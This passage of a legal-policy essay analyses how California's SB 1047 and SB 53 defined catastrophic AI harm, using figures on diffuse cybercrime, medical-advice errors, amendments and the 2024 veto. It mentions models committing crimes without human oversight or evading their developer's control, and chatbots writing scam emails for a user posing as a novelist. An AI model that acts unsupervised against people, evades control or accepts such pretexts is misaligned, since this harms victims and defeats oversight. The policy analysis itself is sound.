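In 2023, theft would have had to increase fivefold to cross the threshold. By 2025, less than a doubling would have been enough, even though the calculation did not assume that the model had become more dangerous. Mowshowitz's suggestion of fixing the threshold in 2024 dollars would hardly have slowed this change, because reported losses grew much faster than prices.

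The last row of the table is an estimate by the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, that includes unreported crimes. It appears in beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). The estimate is about seven times the FBI's total and should be treated with caution, but the reported figures are certainly too low. The FBI called its own 2023 total conservative. When its agents infiltrated the systems of Hive, a ransomware group, they found that only about 20 percent of Hive's victims had reported the crime.

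Whether a model meets Mowshowitz's higher bar also depends on which estimate of losses the developer uses. If "billions" means at least $2 billion, the bar is out of reach for criminals with a 5 percent share of reported losses. They caused about $1.04 billion of damage in 2025, so a model could not have added $2 billion even if they would have stolen nothing without it. On the larger estimate, the same share is $7.4 billion, and an uplift of 27 percent is enough.

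### What the crime figures show about AI

For 2025, the FBI also counted 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. They made up 2.2 percent of all complaints and 4.3 percent of all losses, so their average loss was nearly twice the overall average.

That makes Pope's 5 percent look somewhat too high for reported crime. He applied it to a single open model, while the 4.3 percent covers every AI tool that victims mentioned, including voice cloning and fake videos of celebrities. One model would have needed to be involved in 56 percent of these losses to reach $500 million, even if all the damage its users caused counted.

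Actual losses from AI-enabled fraud may be much higher than the FBI's figure, because victims often can't tell whether a scammer used AI. The FBI cites investment fraud as evidence: complaints that mentioned AI accounted for $632 million of more than $8 billion in losses. But the gap would look the same if most of the scammers had used no AI, so on its own it is weak evidence. The Consumer Federation's figure of $6.3 billion for AI-enabled fraud adds no independent evidence about AI's share, because it is about seven times the FBI's AI figure, and the Federation's figure for all cybercrime is also about seven times the FBI's.

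Phishing and spoofing was the FBI's most common complaint category in 2025, with 191,561 cases, but reported losses were only $215.8 million. Complaints that mentioned AI accounted for $10.3 million of this. A phishing email is often the first step in another crime, such as diverting a company's payments, and the FBI lists business email compromise separately, with losses of more than $3 billion. Whether losses from phishing alone exceed $500 million therefore depends partly on how officials classify the complaints.

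None of these figures measures uplift. The Reuters report mentions an earlier study, led by Fred Heiding, which found that phishing emails from ChatGPT could be just as effective as those written by people at getting university students to click. If so, a skilled fraudster gains little from each message and probably gains more from volume. The FBI notes that scammers can use AI to quickly produce thousands of conversations, each looking different to its target.

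### Difficulty instead of dollars

The added-damage formula is useful for testing the arguments, but SB 1047's counterfactual clause concerned how much harder a harm would be to cause without the model. A model can make a crime much easier to commit without increasing the damage to each victim.

Suppose a gang employs 200 people to write fraudulent messages and steals $600 million a year. With a covered model, it needs only 10 writers but still steals $600 million, because it has too few bank accounts to move more money. The model has added no damage, but the fraud would be significantly more difficult without it. Conversely, if a model had helped every cybercriminal steal 5 percent more in 2025, it would have added about $1 billion of damage without making any single crime noticeably easier.

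The difficulty test nevertheless gives developers a good answer to Pope, at least for now. If the harm in question is $500 million of scattered cybercrime, criminals caused 25 times that much in 2023, when by Mowshowitz's account no released model was large enough to be covered. It is therefore hard to argue that causing such harm again would be significantly more difficult without a covered model.

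This answer could weaken over time. If banks and email providers became so good at stopping old-fashioned scams that only fraudsters with covered models succeeded, large-scale scattered fraud would be significantly more difficult without a covered model. A new open model would then meet the test even if it helped fraudsters no more than the covered models they already had, because the test's baseline was having no covered model at all. Pope's complaint that a model could count without increasing the damage would be correct, provided that (D) covered scattered fraud.

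### Medical errors and the benefits of a model

Diffuse damage is harder to count for medical advice than for fraud. In fraud the person who gains is a criminal, but the same medical tool may injure some patients and save others. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 20 million people ask a chatbot about their symptoms in a year, and that 10,000 of them come to harm after following wrong advice, at an average cost of $100,000 each. Of these 10,000, 7,000 would have made an equally bad decision after a web search. The chatbot also persuades 12,000 other people to see a doctor in time, and each of them avoids harm that would have cost $100,000.

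| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gross harm | 10,000 × $100,000 | $1 billion |
| Added harm | 3,000 × $100,000 | $300 million |
| Harm prevented | 12,000 × $100,000 | $1.2 billion |
| Net effect | $1.2 billion − $300 million | $900 million less harm |

The chatbot's gross harm is twice the $500 million threshold. Its added harm is below the threshold, and it prevents more harm than it adds. If a regulator withdrew it because of its gross harm, the public would be $900 million worse off.

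SB 1047 probably would not have covered the chatbot. Clause (A) requires a weapon and clause (B) a cyberattack. Clause (C) requires conduct that would be a crime if a human did it. An ordinary medical mistake is not a crime, although gross negligence that kills a patient can be. Under the remaining clause, (D), if 200 of the 10,000 patients died, a critic could compare their deaths with the mass casualties in (A), which has no dollar figure. But Mowshowitz's argument also applies here, because (A) requires a weapon as well as casualties. His concession about very large totals doesn't help the critic either, because he spoke of billions and the added harm is $300 million.

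The counterfactual clause also fits medical errors badly. Its wording suits cases where someone is trying to cause harm and finds it easier or harder to do so. Patients who misread their symptoms aren't trying to hurt themselves, and many people made such mistakes before chatbots existed. Medical errors were therefore a weaker example for the critics than phishing.

John Pressman, another participant in the dispute, argued that the law should subtract a model's benefits from its harms. He reasoned that any technology with a large effect on the world will do some harm, because criminals benefit from it along with everyone else, so a fixed limit on harm mostly limits how much effect a technology can have. He proposed a cost-benefit test like the one he understood the Federal Trade Commission to apply to products. It would compare the extra benefit of releasing a model's weights with the extra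 harm.

Mowshowitz liked the aim but objected to the FTC's approach. He thought the FTC acts after the fact and somewhat arbitrarily, and a developer can't take back weights it has already published. If there was to be a cost-benefit test, he wanted developers to complete it before release. He suggested that a developer could either show that its model had no hazardous capabilities and release it, or document the capabilities that might be present and try to show that the benefits outweighed the risks.

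The case for subtracting benefits depends on who receives them. According to the FBI, fraudsters took $50 million from a critical infrastructure construction project in New York in March 2023, and banks froze about $45.9 million of it. If the victim gets that money back, few people would object to subtracting it, although SB 1047 left this unsettled because it did not define "damage". The chatbot helps different patients from the ones it harms, but they all belong to the same group of users and those harmed could have been among those helped, whereas phishing victims get nothing from the criminal's use of a model.

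Subtracting benefits from damage makes least sense for the disasters the bill was mainly about. Suppose that a model is worth $20 billion a year to its users and helps a terrorist group carry out a $5 billion attack. The model would pass a purely net test because its benefits exceed the damage by $15 billion. Developers would also have to estimate the benefits of their own products, which they have an obvious incentive to overestimate.

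### Mowshowitz's proposed additions

Mowshowitz proposed two additions to deal with diffuse damage. He meant them mostly as reassurance, since he believed the bill already excluded the examples that worried people. He wanted lawyers to settle the exact wording.

The first would have required the damage in (D) to be "acute and concentrated", and would have excluded the diffuse downside of a capability that was beneficial on balance. His example was occasional medical mistakes that result from sharing mostly useful information. This change would also have excluded the losses in Pope's calculation. Five percent of the complaints the FBI received in 2023 is about 44,000, and losses spread over that many complaints in a year are not concentrated.

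The concentration requirement would also have cancelled Mowshowitz's concession. Scattered losses of $50 billion are no more concentrated than scattered losses of $500 million, so (D) could not have covered them at any size. The net-benefit wording would have had little effect, because (D) would also have excluded a medical chatbot that did far more harm than good, as long as its victims were scattered. To cover that chatbot, the drafters would have had to keep the net-benefit test and drop the concentration requirement.

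"Concentrated" would also have needed a definition. If a self-spreading program wiped two million home computers in one night, at a cost of $300 each, the $600 million of damage would be concentrated in time but spread over many victims. California's SB 53 later used "single incident" instead, which would probably cover this case.

The first addition applied only to (D), so clause (C) could still have covered scattered thefts by a model acting autonomously. Astral Codex Ten read (C) as covering only a model that goes rogue and commits the crime itself, a narrower reading than the wording required.

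The second addition, which addressed Ng's motor example, would have excluded general productivity gains that criminals happen to share, such as better hiring or email management. Mowshowitz described a model that handles payroll taxes so well that its user can afford to hire someone, who then builds a nuclear bomb. That model would not have a hazardous capability, but a model that explained how to build the bomb would.

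Cyberattacks are harder to sort this way. Finding mistakes in software is an ordinary programming skill, and it is also how attackers get into a power company's systems. If it counted as general productivity, the exclusion would remove much of what clause (B) was meant to cover. Mowshowitz tried to prevent this by excluding only help that did not "directly" enable the hazardous capability, so later disputes would probably have been about that word. In Ball's example, drafting an email to the wastewater plant is general help, while finding the flaw in the plant's control software is direct help. Working out which of the plant's staff is most likely to give up a password is somewhere in between.

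## From hazardous capability to critical harm: the amendments of 2024

After the Senate passed SB 1047 on May 21, the Assembly amended it five times between June 5 and August 22. The second round of amendments removed the term "hazardous capability." The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) proposed the removal at a hearing on June 18 and, according to the bill tracker LegiScan, approved the amended bill that day by 8 votes to 0. LegiPlex dates the next version of the bill to June 20.

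The committee described the change as a simplification. The bill had alternated between "hazardous capability" and "critical harm", and its definition of critical harm only referred to the harms listed under hazardous capability. The committee moved the list to the definition of critical harm, which now meant the listed harms when "caused or enabled by a covered model" or by a derivative, such as a modified copy. The same amendments deleted the limited duty exemption and the counterfactual clause, and these deletions mattered more to developers than the change in terms.

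### Capability and outcome

Suppose a model can find unknown flaws in the software that water utilities run, but its developer keeps the weights on guarded servers and blocks requests for help with attacks. Under the earlier text, the model had a hazardous capability despite these safeguards, so its developer could not claim the exemption. Under the June text, the developer had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing a critical harm, add reasonable safeguards, and not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. Capability still mattered in the assessment, but the ban on release depended on the risk of critical harm. The change would have made little difference to this developer, because the earlier text also allowed release with safeguards.

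Removing the exemption would have affected developers of harmless models more, because they could previously have used it to avoid most of the bill's duties. The committee found it confusing that developers had to judge a model before it existed. It also saw little sense in fully exempting some models from a bill that treated advanced models above a certain size as inherently risky. Without the exemption, compute and training cost determined which developers had duties, and the definition of harm determined only which dangers those developers had to look for.

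After the event, a court can check an outcome more easily than a capability. It can count deaths and repair bills, whereas a dispute about a capability requires experts to argue over what somebody could have done. Before release, however, a developer had to forecast whether an attack might cause $500 million in damage, so the Future of Life Institute's objection that preliminary tests can hardly show this still applied.

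### The exclusion for public information

By June 5, the counterfactual clause had moved close to the baseline Mowshowitz proposed. It compared the harm with a world without any covered model "that does not qualify for a limited duty exemption", so people there could still use large models known to be safe. This largely solved the problem of models that were only good at office work, but the committee deleted the clause two weeks later.

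The committee thought the comparison excused too much harm. It gave the example of an autonomous robot that goes on a stabbing spree, which the bill might not cover because the robot's creator could just as easily have stabbed the victims. One robot would be unlikely to cause $500 million of damage, but the same reasoning could excuse much greater harm caused by a model if human criminals could have caused it too.

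Wiener and the bill's sponsors told the committee that they had meant the clause for information that people could easily find elsewhere. The committee therefore replaced it with an exclusion for harms caused by information that is "otherwise publicly accessible". This widened the definition considerably, because a developer could now cite alternatives to its model only when the harm came from information the model had supplied.

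The June text also took away the developers' best answer to Pope's calculation. Under the old clause, they could reply that criminals already stole billions of dollars a year without covered models. Now they would have had to argue that a newly written phishing email is publicly accessible information, which it isn't, even if any competent fraudster could have written one just as good.

The committee admitted that its solution was imperfect. It said that advanced AI would in effect inherit some of the internet's protections under Section 230, a federal law that limits websites' liability for what their users post. The exclusion also did not deal with information that was online only because another advanced model had produced it. The final text fixed the second problem by requiring a source other than a covered model or its derivative.

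The final text also required that the information be "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person". Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explained why in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. He wrote that information should not escape the definition if only people with highly specialized skills could access it. If a model did the work of an expert and combined obscure virology papers into a method for making and releasing a bioweapon, the resulting harm would count. This amendment narrowed the exclusion and so widened the bill's reach again.

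*My takes on SB 1047*, an essay on LessWrong, called the new test unclear because the ordinary person of tort law seems to know little more than things like "ice makes roads slippery". But the test depends on what an ordinary person can access, not what they already know, so anything on the first page of a web search should qualify. Calvin's own example is harder, because anyone can download a virology paper but very few people can turn twenty of them into a working method. A developer would say that every fact in the model's answer was accessible, and the state would say that the method was not. The state probably has the better argument, because the method is itself information and nobody had published it.

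### The new list of harms

By August 22, the drafters had also rewritten most of the list. The Legislature sent the governor the same definition in September.

| Part of the definition | Earlier wording | Final wording | Effect on reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal link | "used to enable" (February), "caused or enabled" (June) | "caused or materially enabled" | Narrower |
| Model's part in a cyberattack | Not specified | "conducting, or providing precise instructions for conducting" it | Narrower |
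| Adding cyberattacks together | "multiple related incidents" | "series of cyberattacks" | Much the same |
| Model acting alone | "autonomously" | "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision" | Wider |
| Crimes by a model | Any Penal Code violation (February), "serious or violent felony" (June) | Crimes requiring "intent, recklessness, or gross negligence" | Narrower than February, wider than June |
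| Deaths and injuries in clauses (B) and (C) | No alternative to $500 million | "Mass casualties" as an alternative | Wider |
| Unlisted harms | "other threats" | "other grave harms" | Slightly narrower |

The word "materially" addressed critics' fear that developers would be responsible for trivial help. In Calvin's example, a criminal modifies a safe covered model to make it highly dangerous. If the criminal could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch, the original developer has not materially enabled the harm. A related exclusion covered models combined with other software. If a gang's malware shuts down a power grid and a covered model was used only to keep the gang's accounts, the model has not materially contributed to what the malware can do. This partly addressed Ng's complaint about general-purpose tools.

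The new causal test may have weakened the bill in a way its drafters did not want. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a guide to the August version, judges would often ask whether the developer's act was a "but-for cause", one without which the harm would not have happened. Under the February text, a developer could not excuse itself by pointing to a rival's equally dangerous covered model. Under a but-for test it could, because the criminals would have used the rival's model and caused the harm anyway. A court could avoid this result by holding that a company can materially enable a crime even if the criminals could have used another company's model. The definition allows that reading because it does not use the words "but-for".

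For cyberattacks, the new wording excluded Ball's example of a phishing email to a wastewater plant, because a model that writes one email is neither conducting an attack nor giving precise instructions for one. A model that researches the staff, writes to each of them, answers their replies and uses the passwords it collects is conducting the attack. But the wording may have excluded too much. A model that finds the flaw in the plant's control software, but leaves the attacker to work out how to use it, has arguably not given precise instructions, although its help may have been decisive.

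The drafters also dropped the phrase "multiple related incidents", but attacks probably still have to be related in some similar way to count as a "series". Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* still summarized the threshold as $500 million in damages "from related incidents".

Clause (C), on crimes by a model, went through the most versions. Theft and most other serious crimes require a guilty state of mind, and it is unclear how a court would find one in a model. The June text avoided the problem by covering conduct that would be a serious or violent felony if a human did it "with the requisite mental state". Read literally, this could have covered medical mistakes, because a chatbot that wrongly recommends a lethal dose does something that would be murder if a human did it with intent to kill.

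The final text dropped that assumption and required a crime that involves intent, recklessness or gross negligence. This excluded ordinary carelessness, which resolved much of the objection about medical errors. But the final text also removed the limit to serious or violent felonies. California's lists of such felonies include murder, robbery and arson but generally not fraud, so the June version of (C) would have excluded most scams. Without that limit, (C) could cover them again.

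The amendments extended (C) further by replacing "autonomously" with a reference to limited human oversight. This made clear that a model may qualify if its user tells it to steal as much as it can and then leaves it alone. Calvin's overview does not explain this change.

The amendments added mass casualties to (B) and (C), so a cyberattack that killed 300 hospital patients but did little financial damage now fell under (B) without relying on the catch-all clause. The Future of Life Institute had asked for the opposite change, adding financial damage to (A), but the drafters did not make it. A radiological bomb that hurt nobody still had to qualify under the catch-all clause.

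### Scattered losses under the final text

The catch-all clause survived even though Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models and one of the most important companies affected, asked the legislature to remove it. In a July 23 letter to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024) offered to support the bill if legislators made a long list of changes. These included deleting the "vague catch-all critical harm provision" and excluding military and intelligence operations in line with American national security objectives. The final definition does not contain that exclusion either.

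Anthropic had more success with enforcement. It wanted the state to stop punishing companies for inadequate safety plans before any harm had occurred, and the August amendments limited most civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. Wiener said the amendments took the company's concerns into account (Los Angeles Times, 2024). On August 21, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the bill was now about halfway between the original version and Anthropic's proposal, and that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain of this. The letter listed several remaining concerns, mostly about enforcement and audits, but not the catch-all clause.

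The House Science Committee Democrats (2024) told the Assembly's speaker on August 19 that they appreciated the added flexibility and clarity but still saw "substantial problems" with the bill's basic design.

The catch-all's "other threats" had become "other grave threats" by June 5, and the committee then changed "threats" to "harms". The word "grave" supports Mowshowitz's view that an unlisted harm must resemble the listed disasters. Neither change determines whether small losses can add up to a grave harm, and the drafters did not adopt his proposal to require "acute and concentrated" damage.

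The phrase "materially enabled" helps with Pope's calculation, but how much depends on how a court applies it. Suppose that a fifth of Pope's $625 million came from thefts that would have failed without the model, and that in the other thefts the model only saved the criminals time. Under a but-for test, only $125 million counts, which is well below the threshold. If a court treated a large saving of time as material help, all $625 million might count. The final text does not subtract what the criminals would have stolen anyway, so once a model has materially enabled a theft, the whole loss appears to count.

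Clause (C) became more open to diffuse damage than before. It still had no rule on whether losses from separate incidents could be added together, and it now included aiding and abetting a crime. Suppose that 10,000 unconnected fraudsters each run a copy of the same model, which finds victims and talks to them without supervision, and that each fraudster steals $60,000:

10,000 × $60,000 = $600,000,000

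The February text arguably covered only crimes that the model committed itself. The final text could also cover crimes that the model knowingly helped the fraudsters commit. The developer would argue that each copy's conduct is separate and that no copy caused close to $500 million of damage. The state would answer that the clause refers to damage from "an artificial intelligence model" and that these are all copies of one model. The definition does not resolve this dispute.

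Aiding and abetting also normally requires the helper to know about the crime. Reuters reporters found that chatbots would write scam emails for someone who claimed to be a novelist. A human ghostwriter who believed that story would not be an accomplice, so a model given the same story perhaps wouldn't count either. Ordinary phishing also fits the definition poorly, because the criminal supervises the work, asking for each message and sending it himself. The amendments therefore made it less likely that a chatbot's help with phishing would count, but more likely that scams run by AI agents would.

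### Liability for harm of any size

In its July letter, Anthropic proposed relying mainly on liability. Developers would write and publish their own safety plans, and if a catastrophe occurred, a court would consider the quality of the plan when deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care. Anthropic kept the existing threshold for a catastrophe, which was mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage.

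In the letter, Anthropic also answered the comparison between models and ordinary tools. It agreed that courts would rightly not blame a laptop maker if a terrorist used one of its laptops to plan an attack, because the maker has no realistic way to prevent this. But developers can in principle train a model to refuse to take part in destructive acts, so Anthropic argued that they have a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable steps against it. This is a good reply to Ng's electric motor analogy for recognizable attacks, but it is weaker for phishing, because a criminal's request often looks the same as an honest one.

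Gabriel Weil, a law professor, went further in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (2024). He called the bill an important first step but argued that developers of frontier models should be *strictly liable* for the harms their models cause, which means that victims would not have to prove the developer was careless.

Such a rule needs no damage threshold, because the payment grows with the harm. A developer whose model causes a $40 loss owes $40, and one whose model causes a million losses of $1,000 owes $1 billion. The rule also needs no aggregation or catch-all clause, and in principle it covers diffuse damage completely.

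Victims would still have to prove that the model caused their loss. In the earlier example of the medical chatbot, 10,000 patients suffered $100,000 of harm each, but the chatbot caused the harm for only 3,000 of them, and nobody can tell which. If a court requires each patient to show that the chatbot more likely than not caused their harm, all of them lose, because the probability for each is only 30 percent. If the chatbot had caused the harm for 6,000 patients, the probability would be 60 percent and all 10,000 would win.

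| Patients harmed because of the chatbot | Harm it added | Payment if each patient must prove the cause | Payment in proportion to the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 of 10,000 | $300 million | $0 | $300 million |
| 6,000 of 10,000 | $600 million | $1 billion | $600 million |

A court could get the total right by making the developer pay each patient 30 or 60 percent of the loss. But it would need a reliable estimate of the share of the harm that the model added, which Pope and Mowshowitz lacked for cybercrime. Weil's rule removes the dispute over the threshold, but the parties would still dispute what would have happened without the model.

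Fraud is harder still. A victim who loses $1,000 usually doesn't know whether the scammer used AI, let alone whose, and a lawsuit would cost more than the loss. A class action could spread the legal costs, but the members would have dealt with different scammers using different tools. Developers would probably pay nothing for most of these losses.

Strict liability would do much more for losses that are large enough to investigate but below the bill's threshold. If a hospital chain loses $80 million to ransomware and learns from the attackers' logs that a model wrote it, the chain has evidence and a reason to sue. Negligence law already applies to losses of this size, but the chain would have to show what a careful developer would have done, which is hard when, as Anthropic pointed out, best practices in AI safety were still a subject of original research. A developer worth $20 billion cannot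 pay for a $200 billion disaster, so the prospect of a lawsuit deters it less than the danger warrants. Duties to test and plan in advance are most useful for disasters of that size, but the law still has to define which disasters those duties cover.

### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. His main objection was that a law confined to the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might prove equally or more dangerous (Newsom, 2024). The bill did have this gap. A state agency could have changed the compute threshold from 2027, but only the legislature could have changed the requirement that training cost more than $100 million. A biology model that cost $5 million to train would have stayed outside the bill even if it could help someone produce a pathogen.

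He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them, regardless of whether the system operated in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. The June amendments had made the bill more vulnerable to this complaint, because the developer of a large but harmless model could no longer seek the exemption available under the earlier text.

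Newsom's remaining objection was that the bill did not rest on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. None of his stated reasons was an objection to the definition of critical harm. He did not mention the catch-all clause, phishing, the causal test or the $500 million figure, though the same objection could be made to that figure, since the legislature had published no reasoning for it. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he supported safety protocols and enforceable penalties.

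Newsom's remarks about use are still somewhat relevant to diffuse damage. Many small errors can add up in medical advice and other critical decisions, and a law based on the setting where AI is used could cover a cheap diagnostic tool that SB 1047 would not have covered. Newsom did not propose such a law in the message, but pointed to more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" of AI that he had signed in the previous 30 days.

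## California's SB 53 and the single billion-dollar incident

In September 2024, the month of his veto, Newsom asked three experts to advise California on governing advanced AI: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their working group published its final report on June 17, 2025. Wiener had already introduced a new bill, SB 53, and he revised it over the summer to follow some of the group's recommendations. The Senate gave final approval on September 13 by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) gives January 1, 2026 as the law's effective date.

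### The working group's advice

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) sets out eight principles and does not argue for or against any bill. None of them contains a sum of money, but two affect how a legislature might define harm. One is that evidence should include forecasts, simulations and historical comparisons as well as harms that have already happened. Without that principle, there would be little evidence to support a law about disasters that have not yet occurred. The other is that a threshold should follow from the law's purpose, and that lawmakers should be able to replace a metric as well as change its value.

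*SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the July version of the bill, cites a more specific recommendation. The working group advised policymakers to focus on marginal risk, meaning danger beyond what society already accepts from earlier technologies such as search engines. SB 1047's counterfactual clause had a similar purpose, but Wiener did not bring it back. The committee instead defended the bill's listed harms as marginal risks, arguing that each would have required expert-level knowledge before frontier models existed. That is true of nerve agents and most large cyberattacks, but not of theft by deception, which was also on the list.

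The working group also recommended a system for reporting adverse events. In a passage the committee quotes, the group explains that such systems in other fields collect reports of medical complications, equipment malfunctions and near misses, and that officials learn by "aggregating information about incidents from developers and users". This is the group's most suitable recommendation for diffuse damage, because an official who receives ten thousand reports of small losses can notice a pattern that no single victim could see. SB 53 created a reporting system, but only for a few kinds of event, most of them serious.

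### Three versions of the definition

The increase from $500 million to $1 billion came before the working group's final report. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on April 8, describes a much smaller bill that mainly protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster. That version already used the $1 billion figure in a definition of "critical risk".

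| Part of the definition | March 2025 | July 2025 | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term | "Critical risk" | "Catastrophic risk", with a separate "dangerous capability" | "Catastrophic risk" |
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 100 | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Financial threshold | More than $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property" | The same | More than $1 billion in "damage to, or loss of, property" |
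| Causal link | "Result in" | "Materially contribute to" | "Materially contribute to" |
| Aggregation rule | None | "Single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | "Single incident" |
| Cyberattacks | Any | Any that the model conducts or assists | Only with no meaningful human oversight |
| Other crimes by a model | Any requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Extortion, theft, and serious or violent felonies | Murder, assault, extortion and theft |
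| Human role in those crimes | "Limited human intervention" | "Limited human intervention" | "No meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" |

In July, the Assembly committee wrote that the high threshold "creates a regime in which only the most dire situations are captured". That would be just as true of a $2 billion threshold, so it doesn't explain why the drafters chose $1 billion. The drafters also left out the inflation adjustment that SB 1047's final text included. At 3 percent annual inflation, $1 billion will lose half its value in about 23 years, so if the legislature doesn't change the figure, the threshold will fall to SB 1047's level of $500 million, in real terms, around 2049.

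SB 1047 had used "mass casualties" without a number. Lowering SB 53's casualty threshold from 100 to 50, by contrast, made the bill somewhat broader. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the main amendments in its September analysis but left this one out, so the reason for it is unclear. An incident must pass one of the two thresholds by itself, so a cyberattack that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million of property would not qualify.

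The July bill defined a dangerous capability as a model's capacity to do one of four listed things, such as assisting in a cyberattack. The enacted law rewrote the list and refers instead to an incident that involves a model doing one of the things on it. The new list mattered more than the shift from capacity to incident. SB 1047 was amended the same way in June 2024, but the shift made less difference in SB 53 because a developer must still forecast what its model might do, and its published framework must still describe how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

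### Risk, contribution and property

The full definition is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the enacted text. It covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will materially contribute to harm above one of the thresholds.

The law defines neither "foreseeable" nor "material". In ordinary legal use, a risk is foreseeable if a reasonable developer would have anticipated it, and material if it is large enough to matter to a decision. A disaster must therefore be likely enough to be material and large enough to meet a threshold, but the law does not consider expected damage, which is probability multiplied by size. Suppose one model has a 1 percent chance of contributing to a single incident that destroys $20 billion of property, so its expected damage is $200 million. Another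 model is certain to contribute to $5 billion of small thefts. If a 1 percent chance is material, the first model poses a catastrophic risk and the second does not, although the second model's expected damage is 25 times as large.

The four activities cover most of a model's life cycle. "Storage" includes the risk that someone steals the weights from the developer's servers, and "use" includes what the model does inside the company before any release.

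"Materially contribute" is probably easier to satisfy than SB 1047's "caused or materially enabled". A contribution can be one cause among several, so a developer whose model helped with a nerve agent couldn't easily defend itself by showing that a rival's model would have helped just as much. As in SB 1047, "materially" excludes trivial help.

In a letter the committee quotes, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology groups also asked the legislature to clarify that a developer's duties do not extend to models that unaffiliated companies have substantially modified. The enacted definition has no such exclusion. If a developer publishes its weights and a criminal group retrains the model to remove its refusals, the original release could still materially contribute to harm the group causes.

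The law counts "loss of" property as well as damage to it, so theft qualifies even if nothing is damaged. "Property" includes intangible property, which should cover bank balances and valuable data. The September analysis still used the older phrase "rights in money or property" in one passage, which suggests the committee did not think the new wording excluded money. It is less clear whether lost income counts.

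### A single incident

The law does not define "single incident". The best guide to its meaning is the July bill, which also counted damage from one "scheme, or course of conduct". Under that wording, if a gang attacked forty hospitals over six weeks, the victims' losses could have been added together as damage from a single scheme. The enacted law dropped the phrase, and courts often take such a deletion as evidence that the legislature did not want what the deleted words covered. A developer would therefore have a strong argument that the enacted law treats the forty attacks separately.

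The state could answer that the law instructs courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes, and that the definition describes an incident by what the model does, without limiting the number of victims. If one AI agent emptied a million bank accounts in a night without stopping, a court could reasonably call that a single incident. Thefts that went on longer or involved more separate decisions would look more like the course of conduct that the drafters had removed.

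Neither version would have covered harm from thousands of unconnected fraudsters, since they share no scheme. But the July bill would have covered organized campaigns, and SB 1047's "series of cyberattacks" would have covered some of them. The enacted law is therefore the most restrictive of the Californian texts about adding harms together.

The single-incident rule also applies to casualties. The phrase "arising from a single incident" could be read as describing only the property damage, but in its analysis the committee lists both thresholds and then says that "such harm" must arise from a single incident. So if a model gave expert help to 60 unconnected poisoners who each killed one person, the 60 deaths would not meet the casualty threshold.

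### The three kinds of conduct

The harm must arise from an incident in which a frontier model does at least one of three things. It gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It acts with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, and its conduct is a cyberattack or would be one of four crimes if a human committed it. It evades the control of its developer or user.

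#### Weapons

The weapons clause closes the gap that the Future of Life Institute found in SB 1047. Property damage is now enough for every item on the list, so a radiological bomb that contaminated a business district and caused $5 billion in damage would count even if it hurt no one.

The words "expert-level assistance" also partly replace the old counterfactual clause. A model that translates documents for a terrorist group or keeps its accounts makes the group more efficient, but it gives no expert help with the weapon. SB 53's clause applies even if the group could have hired a human expert instead. Unlike the clause on cyberattacks, it also applies however closely people direct the model.

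#### Cyberattacks

SB 53 does not define "cyberattack" or require an attack on critical infrastructure, and it has no equivalent of SB 1047's reference to harm "in the state". If a model released a self-spreading program that wiped four million home computers in one night, at a cost of $300 each, the $1.2 billion of damage would qualify.

The requirement that no human meaningfully oversees the attack excludes much more than these changes add. On a plain reading, the clause doesn't cover an attack that people direct, no matter how much the model helped or how large the damage was. In the earlier example, criminals use a model to write ransomware and then shut down a chain of hospitals. Even if that attack cost $5 billion, it would qualify only if the criminals let the model run it by itself.

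Oddly, this means that two gangs could use the same model to do the same damage to the same power company, and only the gang that supervised the model less would have caused the kind of harm the law covers. The distinction makes some sense if the aim is to identify what is new about AI, because criminals have always directed their own attacks. It makes less sense as a measure of danger, because a model that lets five amateurs do the work of fifty specialists is dangerous however closely they supervise it.

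The committee's July analysis justified the clause partly by saying that a frontier model can write the code for a virus, which once took a skilled computer scientist. At the time, the bill covered a model that "assists" in a cyberattack. The committee's September analysis repeats this justification, although the amended definition no longer covers a model that writes a virus for a human attacker. The legislature's findings also name "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" as a catastrophic risk, without requiring that the model act unsupervised. A court that wanted to read the clause broadly could cite these passages, but it would still have to reconcile that reading with the words "no meaningful human oversight".

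The word "meaningful" in SB 53 leaves some room for interpretation. A criminal who chooses each target and approves each step is clearly supervising the model, unlike one who tells an agent to attack as many power companies as it can and then leaves it unsupervised. Many attackers will fall in between, perhaps reading a summary once a day and occasionally changing the target. SB 1047's final wording, "limited human oversight", would have covered most of them. SB 53 covers them only if a court decides that their supervision was too superficial to be meaningful.

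#### Murder, assault, extortion and theft

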